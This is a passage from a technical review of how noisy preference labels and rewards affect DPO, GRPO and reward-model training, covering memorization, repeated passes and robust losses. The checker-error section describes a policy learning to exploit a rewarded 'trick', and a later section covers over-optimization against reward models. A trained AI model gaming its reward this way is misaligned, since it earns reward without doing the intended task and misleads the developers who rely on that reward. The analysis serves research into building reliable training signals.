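In the earlier figures, each extra percentage point of noise lowered the win rate far more when the noise rate was above 40% than when it was below 30%. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%.

A loss of usable information could produce this bend without any memorization. By Im and Li's rule for how much data noisy labels require, 100,000 noisy pairs are equivalent to about 36,000 clean pairs at a flip rate of 20%, but only 1,000 at 45%. A model may learn most of what it can from 36,000 clean pairs, so the first flips do little harm. Near 50%, each further increase in the flip rate removes much of the remaining information.

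When half the labels were wrong, the win rate fell below 50%, so training made the model worse. Such labels contain no information about which response is better, so the model must have changed either because it fitted arbitrary labels or because DPO has side effects of its own. This result is the study's closest measure of the harm from fitting noise, but no developer would knowingly train on such data.

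### Regularization and filtering

Gao and colleagues tried two standard ways to restrain the model. They raised DPO's constant $\beta$, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, and they increased dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Raising $\beta$ generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate on summaries. Increasing dropout did significant harm.

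If memorized labels had caused most of the damage, we might expect restraints like these to help at high noise rates. Their failure is only weak evidence that memorization played a small part, because neither method specifically stops a model from fitting wrong labels, and both also slow learning from correct ones.

Filtering worked better for some kinds of noise. The researchers kept only pairs with a large enough gap between the two gold scores. A confidence threshold of 0.8 (a gap of about 1.4) removed more than half the pairs but consistently improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise. Those kinds of noise mainly affect pairs with close scores, so the remaining labels were more accurate. A threshold of 0.99 removed too much data and lowered performance.

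Under random noise, filtering left the noise rate unchanged and didn't help. The filter apparently considered only the size of the score gap, since checking whether each label agreed with the gold model would have caught every random flip. Developers have no gold model to supply the confidence scores, so a filter based on an ordinary reward model would probably achieve a smaller improvement under the other two kinds of noise than this one did.

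### Flipped safety preferences

Neither of Gao and colleagues' tasks was about safety. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF and evaluated the trained models on clean data. Without added flips, DPO raised the safety win rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 44.9% to 73.7%, but raised that of the older Pythia-2.8B only from 40.2% to 44.2%. The DPO-trained models' win rates fell markedly as the researchers flipped more labels.

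The most robust method in the comparison also used scores from a separate safety model, which other researchers had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF without the added flips. The method's advantage at high flip rates therefore comes partly from cleaner labels.

In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models on the harmless part of HH-RLHF with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped. A safety classifier classified each model's responses to 100 prompts as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4 compared them with those from a supervised fine-tuned model.

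| Added flips | Approximate total noise | Safe responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 45% | 59.3% |
| 30% | 36% | 42% | 56.8% |
| 40% | 43% | 38% | 53.4% |

The second column roughly corrects for labels that were already wrong before the flips. If a share $a$ of the original labels is wrong and researchers flip a share $b$ at random, the total share of wrong labels is $a + b - 2ab$, since some flips correct a mistake. The table assumes that $a$ is 15%, close to the share of random HH-RLHF training pairs that Gemini flagged in Song and colleagues' audit. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by relabelling every pair with the gold model.

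The drop from 45% to 38% is only seven responses out of 100, which chance could easily produce in a single comparison. The downward trend is more convincing because all ten methods that Zhu and colleagues compared had safety rates three to seven points lower at 40% flips than at 20%. They don't report results without added flips, so the figures show the effect of making noisy data noisier, not the full effect of noise.

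The safety rate also counts useless answers as safe. In one example, a user asks how to take their sister for a walk by the river and push her in. A model trained with the researchers' method responds with a long, unrelated story about Mother's Day, and the classifier marks it as harmless. A model could therefore score well on this measure without learning to recognize a harmful request. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred responses in the training data are also useless.

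At a noise rate of 40%, DPO's safety rate was only 38%, both with random flips and with errors concentrated on close calls. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for helpfulness.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on 128 HH-RLHF pairs. They split the pairs in half by how clearly the model separated the two responses before training. A separate reward model agreed with 82.8% of the labels in the clearer half but only 59.4% in the other half. DPO's training loss fell at nearly the same rate in both halves and was similarly low after 30 steps. With so few pairs, DPO seems to fit doubtful labels as readily as reliable ones, much as Frei and colleagues proved for simple networks. The researchers didn't test whether fitting the doubtful labels made the model's answers worse.

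### A case in which noise raised accuracy

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) report an apparent exception in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Their method adds a second kind of label that records which of two preferences is stronger. For example, a labeller might consider A much better than B but C only slightly better than D. The method then trains the model to put a larger margin between A and B than between C and D.

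The researchers flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of these second labels. In one variant of the method, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data set rose slightly as noise increased. At 50%, the labels contained no information about which preference was stronger, but accuracy was no lower. When the errors fell mainly on preferences of similar strength, accuracy rose from 80.6% at the lowest noise setting to 84.3% at the highest.

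These flips are much less harmful than ordinary ones because they never reverse which response is better. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big),$$

where $m_{\text{strong}}$ and $m_{\text{weak}}$ are the margins of the two pairs. Training treats $m_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number, never below zero, and changes only $m_{\text{strong}}$. If the label is flipped, the two pairs swap places, so the model trains on C and D and not on A and B. It still learns that C is better than D, but the target for the margin is wrong.

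In the variant whose accuracy rose, weak preferences make up a large share of the comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the model from overfitting to those preferences. They may be right, but the noise didn't improve the model's writing. As they flipped more labels at random, the win rate fell and the model's margins reflected the strength of each preference less accurately. With errors on similar preferences, the win rate stayed at about 56%. Measuring only accuracy on held-out pairs would not have revealed the harm from random flips.

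### Why reinforcement learning is different

In DPO, the training responses are fixed. A mislabelled pair pulls the model in the wrong direction, but the pull weakens once the model fits that pair. How much harm this does depends on how far the mistake spreads to other prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and shifts towards those that earn high rewards. If a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the model being trained can learn to produce it more often, even if it was rare in the labelled data.

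Most experiments on noisy rewards use tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, usually 1 if it matches the recorded answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

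Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, but the data set records it as 15. Of the model's 16 answers, four are 12, four are 15, and eight are other numbers. Each answer of 15 gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every other answer, including the correct ones, gets about −0.58. The model becomes more likely to answer 15, and so more likely to be wrongly rewarded next time. If none of the 16 answers had been 15, every reward would have been 0 and the question would have had no effect. A wrong label therefore does the most direct harm when it matches a mistake the model already makes.

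### False positives and false negatives

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative withholds the reward from a correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how both affect GRPO. Their result depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the checker rewards, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index.

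Let $b$ be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. In their simplified model of training, this probability changes over time as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\alpha\,\frac{J}{s(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $s(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive when the model gives both correct and wrong answers, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually die out. If $J$ is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, the model doesn't improve or get worse on average.

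| Checker | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 20% of rewards flipped at random | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Too strict | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Too lenient | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Rewards everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Prefers wrong answers | 40% | 60% | −0.2 |

If rewards flip at random with probability $\eta$, then $J = 1-2\eta$, the same factor by which random flips shrink the learning signal in preference training. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as $J$ is positive. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs, corrupting its rewards by varying amounts. As the theory predicts, accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

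The too-strict and too-lenient checkers have the same $J$, but the theory predicts that the model learns at different speeds with them. When a model gives mostly correct answers, the lenient checker, which has no false negatives, gives almost every answer the same reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is then small, so the few remaining differences have a larger effect on training. The strict checker's false negatives keep the rewards varying, which removes this advantage. A model that starts with half its answers wrong takes about four times as long to reach 1% wrong with the strict checker as with the lenient one.

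The calculation that makes false positives look like the lesser problem assumes that the checker rewards all wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose a checker rewards 90% of correct answers, 10% of most wrong answers, and every answer that uses a certain trick. If only 1% of wrong answers use the trick at first, $J$ starts at about 0.79, well inside the learning range. But answers that use the trick earn more reward on average than correct answers, so a policy that keeps maximizing its reward will eventually favor the trick. As the trick spreads, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ can turn negative. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, in which case $J$ gives only the current direction of learning. A checker's error rate measured before training can therefore predict the final result poorly.

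### The dispute over robustness

Some researchers have reported that reinforcement learning tolerates very noisy rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a model on math problems whose recorded answers were all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, was within about five percentage points of the accuracy the same model reached when trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues (2025) found large improvements even when up to 40% of the rewards were flipped at random.

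In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute these conclusions. They checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers from *Spurious Rewards* and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the data set recorded only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to match an answer to the recorded one because it was in a different format.

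They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to remove any "incorrect" label that matched one of those answers. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. The researchers inspected 100 random examples from the final round by hand and found no errors by the judge.

They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers and another on correct ones. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box, whatever the answer was. Much of the improvement that earlier researchers saw with wrong labels may therefore have come from learning the expected format.

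The wrong answers came from the same base model, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. During training, its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on correct ones. Every label in the noisy set was wrong, so the reward directly measures how often the model reproduced wrong labels, a measure few other studies of noisy training provide. But for the same reason, the experiment can't show what fitting wrong labels adds to the harm from noise when a model is also learning from correct ones.

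Greedy accuracy, measured on the model's single most likely answer, understated the damage. When the models had several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the base model before reinforcement learning. Its solutions to AIME problems were also about 30% shorter than those of the model trained on correct labels. Using random numbers as labels did more harm than using plausible mistakes and left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's, possibly because GRPO gives a very large advantage to a rare answer that matches the label, so a few lucky guesses can have a strong effect.

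Training only on wrong labels can fairly be called "destructive", but lower noise rates did much less harm. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong, compared with 9.8 points when all were wrong. The drop in accuracy seems to grow fairly steadily with the noise rate, without the sharp bend that Gao and colleagues found. That difference makes sense because a flipped preference is the exact opposite of the correct label, so the signal disappears when half the labels are flipped, whereas a wrong number isn't the opposite of the right one and a model can still learn the format from it.

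The two sides' results are also closer than their titles suggest. Models trained on supposedly all-wrong labels scored about five points lower than those trained on correct labels in *Spurious Rewards*, and about nine points lower in Zhu and Kang's experiment. If the loss grows roughly in proportion to the noise rate, having 16% of the labels correct would recover only about two points. The contaminated data would then explain part of the difference between the two results, and the rest could come from training settings or chance.

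Zhu and Kang's objection to the study by Lv and colleagues concerns the type of noise. If each reward flips independently with a probability of 40%, correct answers still earn more on average, and $J$ is 0.2. A wrong recorded answer, however, causes the same error every time. No correct answer to that question is rewarded, so the true-positive rate is zero, and $J$ is negative whenever the model sometimes gives the recorded answer. "Rate, not fate" can therefore hold for random flips but not for wrong recorded answers. More training doesn't correct the errors on those questions, although the model may learn enough from other questions to overcome them.

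Human errors had a similar effect in a second experiment by Zhu and Kang. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning plain questions into database queries, and found and corrected mistakes in 372 of them (62%). They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. On a corrected test set, models trained on the original data were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected data. In the mathematics experiment, Zhu and Kang tried five algorithms designed to improve or stabilize training, and none reliably recovered the lost accuracy when half the labels were wrong. The one that corrects for noise didn't reliably help on BIRD either.

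### From mathematics and code to safety

All this evidence on noisy rewards comes from mathematics and code, where an answer is usually either right or wrong. Safety training often uses a reward model that gives a continuous score and was trained on labels from people who disagree. Developers also commonly penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit a mistake in the reward. We therefore can't use the numbers from mathematics to estimate how much harm a given error rate would do in safety training.

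The difference between random and repeated errors probably does carry over. In the earlier medication example, a reward model that learns the majority view will be wrong about nearly every medication request, so $J$ will be close to −1 on those requests, though the model could still be 90% accurate overall. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy towards the wrong response on medication. This could happen even if the reward model hadn't memorized any labels.

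## What reward models memorize, and what repeated passes do

A reward model can agree with the label on a training pair because it has learned a general rule that covers the pair, or because it has memorized the pair itself. Training accuracy is the same in both cases. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by comparing models trained with the pair to models trained without it.

Many developers train a reward model for only one pass over their preference data because they fear it will memorize the labels on a second. Published results for a second pass range from collapse to clear improvement.

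### Counterfactual memorization

Counterfactual memorization is the amount by which training on a pair changes a model's judgement of that pair. If $p_i$ is the probability that a reward model gives to the label on pair $i$, then

$$\text{CM}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid \text{pair } i \text{ in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid \text{pair } i \text{ held out}\big],$$

where each term is an average over several models. This is a graded version of Feldman's definition of a memorized label. Suppose a user prefers a one-word answer to a long explanation. If models that never saw the pair give its label a 30% probability on average, and models that trained on it give 75%, the score is 45 percentage points. For a pair that goes from 92% to 95%, the score is only 3 points, because the rest of the data had already taught the models the right answer.

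A wrong label usually scores high, because a model that has learned the right rule gives the label a low probability until it trains on that example. Correct labels on unusual pairs also score high, as expected from the long-tail argument, so a high score doesn't show that a label is wrong.

The score also counts gains in confidence that don't change which response the model ranks first. A rise from 60% to 95% scores 35 points, the same as a rise from 30% to 65%, which does change the ranking.

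### Which pairs the models memorized

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured counterfactual memorization on two sets of human preferences. The PRISM set, the source of the unstable ratings described earlier, has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users, who rated responses from 21 language models from 1 to 100. The Community Alignment set has about 137,000 English pairs from 770 users, who picked the best of four responses from a single model.

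For each data set, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that 20 models trained on any given pair and five did not. Each model started from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and made three passes over its data. They used low-rank updates with 22.5 million parameters, about 490 per training pair in PRISM and 205 in Community Alignment.

The researchers held out whole users rather than single pairs, so that a model couldn't learn a user's tastes from that user's other choices. Holding out one user removes an average of about 41 pairs from PRISM and 178 from Community Alignment, so a pair's score also includes anything the models learn from the same user's other pairs. The researchers think this matters little, because scores varied much more within users than between them.

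Most pairs needed little memorization because the models usually predicted the label correctly whether or not they had trained on it. To find out what the few pairs with high memorization scores had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They trained a small network to predict the scores from these features and from information about the users and models. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

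Strong preferences were among the best predictors of memorization. When a PRISM user had rated one response far above the other, models that trained on the pair gave its label a high probability. Models that hadn't trained on it were hardly more confident than usual unless the gap was extreme, even though the pair was easy for the user.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because the models lowered their training loss by enlarging margins on pairs where it was safe to do so. They think an ideal reward model would handle obvious pairs with general rules and memorize only subtle or controversial ones. But the pattern is somewhat reassuring when labels are noisy. People make more mistakes on close calls than on clear ones, so a model that mostly memorizes strong preferences mostly memorizes correct labels.

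The set-up may explain part of the pattern. On PRISM, the training loss included the gap between the user's ratings. On Community Alignment, users only picked a favourite, so the researchers estimated the strength of a preference from responses that several users had judged. Where those users disagreed, no model could fit all their labels.

The reward models also memorized quirks of the data collection. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models learned to favour the style of the language models that users generally liked, then had to memorize the cases where a user preferred a less popular model's response. On Community Alignment, the reward models memorized more pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no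 clear difference in their English or topics. The researchers conclude that the reward models had memorized a trace of the recruitment round, but education and round overlap so much that a real difference in taste between education groups could also explain the result.

Length had a similar effect. The models predicted that users would prefer longer, more complex responses, and memorized the exceptions. On PRISM, the pairs with the highest scores often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

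Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. It memorized slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The same features predicted its memorization. They don't extend the conclusion to models with more than 10 billion parameters.

### Refusals as exceptions

The most important result for safety concerns refusals. On PRISM, the reward models easily ranked a response that complied with the request above one that didn't, even on unseen pairs, but they did much worse when the user had preferred the refusal. Preferred responses with disclaimers or comments about being an AI also had high memorization scores. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models "naturally generalize to complying responses but must memorize refusals." Community Alignment had too few such differences to test this.

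If a reward model has learned the rule that answering is better than refusing, it can fit a label that wrongly marks a harmful answer as better without memorizing anything, and the label strengthens the rule. A label that wrongly marks refusing a harmless question as better contradicts the rule, so the model has to memorize it. Memorizing it may limit the damage to that request and similar ones.

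Correct labels that favor a refusal also contradict the rule. A model that memorizes them as exceptions may still score the harmful answer higher on a new harmful request. If a developer tries to prevent memorization, the model may lose these correct exceptions along with the mistakes.

How far this applies depends on the data. PRISM consists mostly of general conversation, where people usually want an answer, so a rule that favours compliance is usually right. In a data set full of harmful requests, a reward model could learn the opposite rule, much as the supervised models described earlier learned a fixed refusal. Even in PRISM, the rare pairs in which one response obviously broke a moderation policy were easier for the reward models to rank, whether or not the models had trained on them. Memorization may therefore matter most for refusals of requests that aren't obviously harmful.

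The study shows associations, not causes. Refusals tend to be short, for example, so a reward model that gives long responses higher scores would also appear to penalize refusals. The network that predicts memorization is meant to separate such features, but it can only use the combinations that occur in the data. Verhoeven and colleagues say that a causal test would require changing the reward model's internal representations directly. The scores for single pairs are also noisy, because each pair's held-out average comes from only five models.

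### Labels that stay unfitted

Reward models often finish training without fitting all their labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders and averaged their margins on each training pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning the models still tended to rank those pairs against their labels.

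Many of these labels are probably wrong. The researchers sorted held-out pairs by the same average and used GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest margins, but only 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the original label is wrong. The share of unfitted pairs is also larger than the 14.9% that Gemini flagged as wrong in a random sample of the training data, which suggests that some unfitted labels are correct but difficult.

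Easy pairs cause a different problem. When the researchers trained a model on only the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, its training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while its validation loss rose. They concluded that it had learned surface patterns.

Length is one such pattern. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the margins of 7-billion-parameter reward models over several passes through three data sets. Most margins stayed near zero. When a model was confident, it usually favoured the longer response, whether it was right or wrong. Some pairs with a shorter preferred response therefore had strongly negative margins despite repeated training on them. But Singhal and colleagues averaged each margin over all passes after the first, so a pair that the model fitted only at the end could still look unfitted.

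### Second and third passes

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on the company's 111-billion-parameter language model, has the strongest warning against reusing preference data. It says that reward models memorize so much that a second pass over the data causes a "catastrophic collapse in performance", but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the settings that produced the collapse. It uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, not the technical sense from the theory of overfitting.

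Cohere responded by training in two stages. The first was a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples, which several reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples and a much lower learning rate, which made each update smaller. Many of the labels were probabilities, and even the most trusted of these were set to 0.999. The loss for a 0.999 label is lowest at a margin of about 6.9, so minimizing it did not push margins up without limit.

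Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report actual scores for repeated passes. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and on most of them a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, with three learning rates and up to three passes:

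| Learning rate | Average: 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | Safety: 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 | 75.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

A second pass helped at the two lower rates, and every extra pass hurt at the highest rate. Two runs with identical listed settings differed by 0.9 points, so the gains of about three points are probably real, but smaller differences may be due to chance.

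The nine average scores rise and then fall as total training increases, if we measure total training roughly as the learning rate times the number of passes. In units of 0.000001, the score rises from 57.2 at 1 unit to about 60 at 2 and 3 units, peaks at 63.5 at 6 units, and then falls to 61.9 at 9, 55.6 at 20, 52.9 at 40 and 49.8 at 60. Three passes at the lowest rate and one pass at the middle rate both come to 3 units, and both scored 60.0. The number of passes alone is therefore a poor measure of how far training has gone. Multiplying the two is only approximate, since a high learning rate can do damage even in a single pass.

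A second pass can also lower the safety score while barely changing the average. When Malik and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model instead, the second pass moved the average only from 63.4 to 63.7, but the safety score fell from 88.0 to 78.4. A gain of about 15 points on questions with several correct answers helped keep the average steady.

The safety score doesn't measure whether extra passes make a reward model more likely to favour false refusals. Each safety prompt comes with one appropriate refusal and three responses that comply, so a model that always favoured refusals would get a perfect score.

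Malik and colleagues also reversed preferences in the training data to produce bad reward models. They don't state the flip rate, but one of these models scored 6.1, far below guessing, so it must have learned largely reversed preferences. The other two scored 21.9 and 42.0. Reinforcement learning with the three models, in that order, changed the language model's average score on other tests from 54.1 to 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4. Comparable reward models trained on the original labels raised it to about 60. The researchers trained all three bad models for only one pass, so these results show the harm from reversed labels but not the added effect of a second pass over them.

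### Why the results disagree

Learning rates explain part of the conflict. Cohere's first stage had a peak rate of 0.00004, twice the highest in the table. If the company saw the collapse at a similar rate, the two reports may not conflict at all. But Cohere also averaged each update in that stage over 1,024 samples, and a batch that large usually makes a high rate less risky.

The labels also differ. GPT-4o alone labelled the pairs behind the table, so those labels are probably fairly consistent, and a second pass would mostly reinforce general rules. The PRISM labels come from 1,400 people with differing tastes, so there are many more exceptions to memorize. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 65% after one pass to 63% after three on PRISM, and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. No experiment here varied both label noise and the number of passes, so this explanation is untested.

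The same response can appear several times in one pass over a reward model's training data. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so a single response could appear in up to eight comparisons. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled these comparisons into one data set, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. Malik and colleagues cite reports from 2022 to 2024 whose developers made one pass, and others whose developers got strong results with two or more, but few of those developers published results comparing different numbers of passes.

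Studies also test reward models against labels of different quality. If a quarter of the held-out labels are flipped at random, a change in clean accuracy looks half as large when measured against them. The falls of two and three points on PRISM and Community Alignment would then correspond to falls of four and six points in clean accuracy. The benchmark in *RewardBench 2* has carefully checked answers, so it should show changes closer to their full size.

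Validation loss can also get worse when only the model's confidence changes, as in the earlier 70–30 example. If a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and further training increases the size of every margin from 1 to 3, its loss rises from 0.61 to 0.95, while its accuracy stays the same.

Whether the larger margins do harm depends on how the developer uses the scores. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will get the same answer either way. In reinforcement learning, unless the developer rescales the scores, tripling them has the same effect as using a third of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

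As described earlier, human ratings of InstructGPT's supervised model kept improving after validation loss had begun to rise. That model was trained on example answers, and a language model can write better answers while giving a lower probability to the exact wording of a held-out one. A reward model is trained on preference pairs, and its only task is to rank responses. The InstructGPT result is therefore a reason to distrust validation loss, but it doesn't justify training reward models for 16 passes.

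A drop in the reward model's benchmark score may not carry over fully to the final language model either. Training for three passes instead of one lowered the reward model's score by 5.8 points at the highest learning rate in the table. When Malik and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, the average result fell by 3.5 points, from 51.5 to 48.0. After reinforcement learning, it fell by only half a point, from 60.7 to 60.2. However, they reported the best checkpoint from each set of reinforcement learning runs, which leaves out any later decline.

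### Validation loss and over-optimization

That later decline is called over-optimization. As a language model trains against a reward model, its scores keep rising, but past some point its answers get worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to capture. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model as the standard, much as Gao and colleagues did for flipped preferences.

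Researchers trained five small reward models, each with 44 million parameters, for five passes over the same data without added noise. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, and their validation losses were similar. The researchers then used each model to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to a prompt. The model with the highest validation loss showed no over-optimization, while others with lower losses did. Validation loss therefore failed to identify the model least prone to over-optimization, but with only five models and small differences in loss, the experiment doesn't prove that the measure is useless.

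Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest can fail even when the model's average loss is low. If the model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000, its average loss hardly changes. But among 12,500 answers, about a dozen will be overrated this way, and one of them is likely to get the highest score. Reinforcement learning can find such answers too.

Noisy labels seem to make the problem worse. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, over-optimization was easier to observe. Reward models trained on the same data also disagreed more about the language model's answers from the start of reinforcement learning, possibly because each had fitted the wrong labels in its own way. But all the reward models had made five passes, so the comparison doesn't show whether stopping before they fitted those labels would have reduced the harm.

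## Whether preventing the fit improves the result

If fitting wrong labels does no harm, preventing the fit should improve the model very little. Researchers have tried to prevent it by changing the loss, stopping training early and cleaning the data, and many of these methods produce better models. But these gains don't prove that the fit was harmful, because each method also has other effects. For example, early stopping also cuts short the learning of correct labels, and cleaning may add knowledge that the original labels never contained.

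### Two corrections to the DPO loss

Both corrections need an assumed flip rate, $\epsilon$. If a pair has a margin of $m$ in the labelled direction, DPO's loss is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, and the loss for the reversed label would be $\ell(-m)$. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) + \epsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

This is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that treats each label as probably right, not certainly right. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts the reversed label's loss:

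$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) - \epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

At a 20% flip rate, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the given label's loss minus 0.33 times the reversed label's. Because the given label is correct 80% of the time, the correct label's loss has an average weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the wrong label's loss has an average weight of 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. On average, the corrected loss therefore equals the loss that clean labels would give. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved the same in *CleanRM* for a more general correction, in which every example has its own flip rates.

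Neither loss stops a flexible model from fitting wrong labels. The table shows where the margins settle at a 20% flip rate in two extreme cases. In the first, the model has learned only a general rule, so its margins favour the better response. In the second, it has memorized every pair, so each margin favours the response labelled as better, even when the label is wrong.

| Loss | General rule only | Every pair memorized |
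|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | No limit |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | No limit | No limit |

With cDPO, a memorizing model is less confident, but it still ranks every mislabelled pair the wrong way round. With rDPO, memorizing lowers the loss even further, because rDPO subtracts the reversed label's loss, which grows with the margin. The total falls below zero and keeps falling, reaching about −3.3 at a margin of 10. rDPO's guarantee applies to the average over all the ways the labels might have flipped, but a model trains on only one of them.

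rDPO does change the relative weight of pairs while the model is still learning a general rule. At a 20% flip rate, a pair with a margin of −3 has about 3.4 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3, compared with 20 times in ordinary DPO, so mislabelled pairs gain much less influence as training continues.

### When the flip rate is unknown or uneven

The cancellation works only if $\epsilon$ is the true flip rate. If a developer assumes 20% and the true rate is 30%, training proceeds as if 17% of the labels were still wrong. If the true rate is instead 10%, rDPO overcorrects. Even a model that has learned only the general rule can then lower its loss without limit by increasing its margins.

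The method becomes unstable as the flip rate nears 50%, because the formula divides by $1-2\epsilon$, and at exactly 50% it is undefined. The two multipliers are 3 and −2 at a flip rate of 40%, 5.5 and −4.5 at 45%, and 25.5 and −24.5 at 49%. The average is still right, but such large multipliers magnify chance differences in which labels flipped.

The correction also works only if the flips are random. In the earlier medication example, 60% of the labels on one topic are wrong, but only 6% of all labels are. If the developer sets $\epsilon$ to 6%, the wrong label still has 61% of the weight on medication requests, so the model learns the wrong rule there, as it would have without the correction.

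Pan and colleagues compared correcting for label errors with one global flip rate and with a separate estimate for each response. They trained reward models on single responses with yes-or-no labels, and made the chance of a flip depend on how another reward model scored the response. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the uncorrected model explained 65% of the variation in the correct labels. Using one global flip rate raised this to 69%, and using a separate estimate for each response raised it to 80%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from estimating how likely each label was to be wrong, which required some clean labels.

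A robust method can even do worse than plain DPO when errors follow the content. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with two kinds of added flips. Some were random, and others depended on response length, so that the labels wrongly favoured shorter responses. The robust method was Dr. DPO, which is neither cDPO nor rDPO. It gives less weight to pairs that the model currently ranks against their labels. The figures are the share of test pairs that each model ranked correctly:

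| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
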